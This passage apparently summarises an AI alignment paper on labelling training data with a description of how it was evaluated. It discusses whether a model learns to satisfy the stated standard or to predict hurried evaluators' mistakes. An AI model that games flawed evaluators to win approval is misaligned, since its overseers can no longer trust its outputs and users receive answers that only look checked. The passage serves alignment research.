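The method's effect depends on how the model uses the label. The model may use it to work out how the actual evaluators behave, including their mistakes, or it may take the description itself as the standard. Suppose the label reads "checked by an expert", but the experts are often in a hurry. A model that predicts the evaluators' behaviour gives answers that a hurried expert would approve, whereas one that follows the description gives answers that would pass a careful check. As with the engineer who labels programs, both get the same reward if the experts made no mistakes during training. The model may also disregard a label that describes an implausibly thorough evaluation. The paper therefore claims that the method can improve control and robustness, but not that it fully solves the specification problem.
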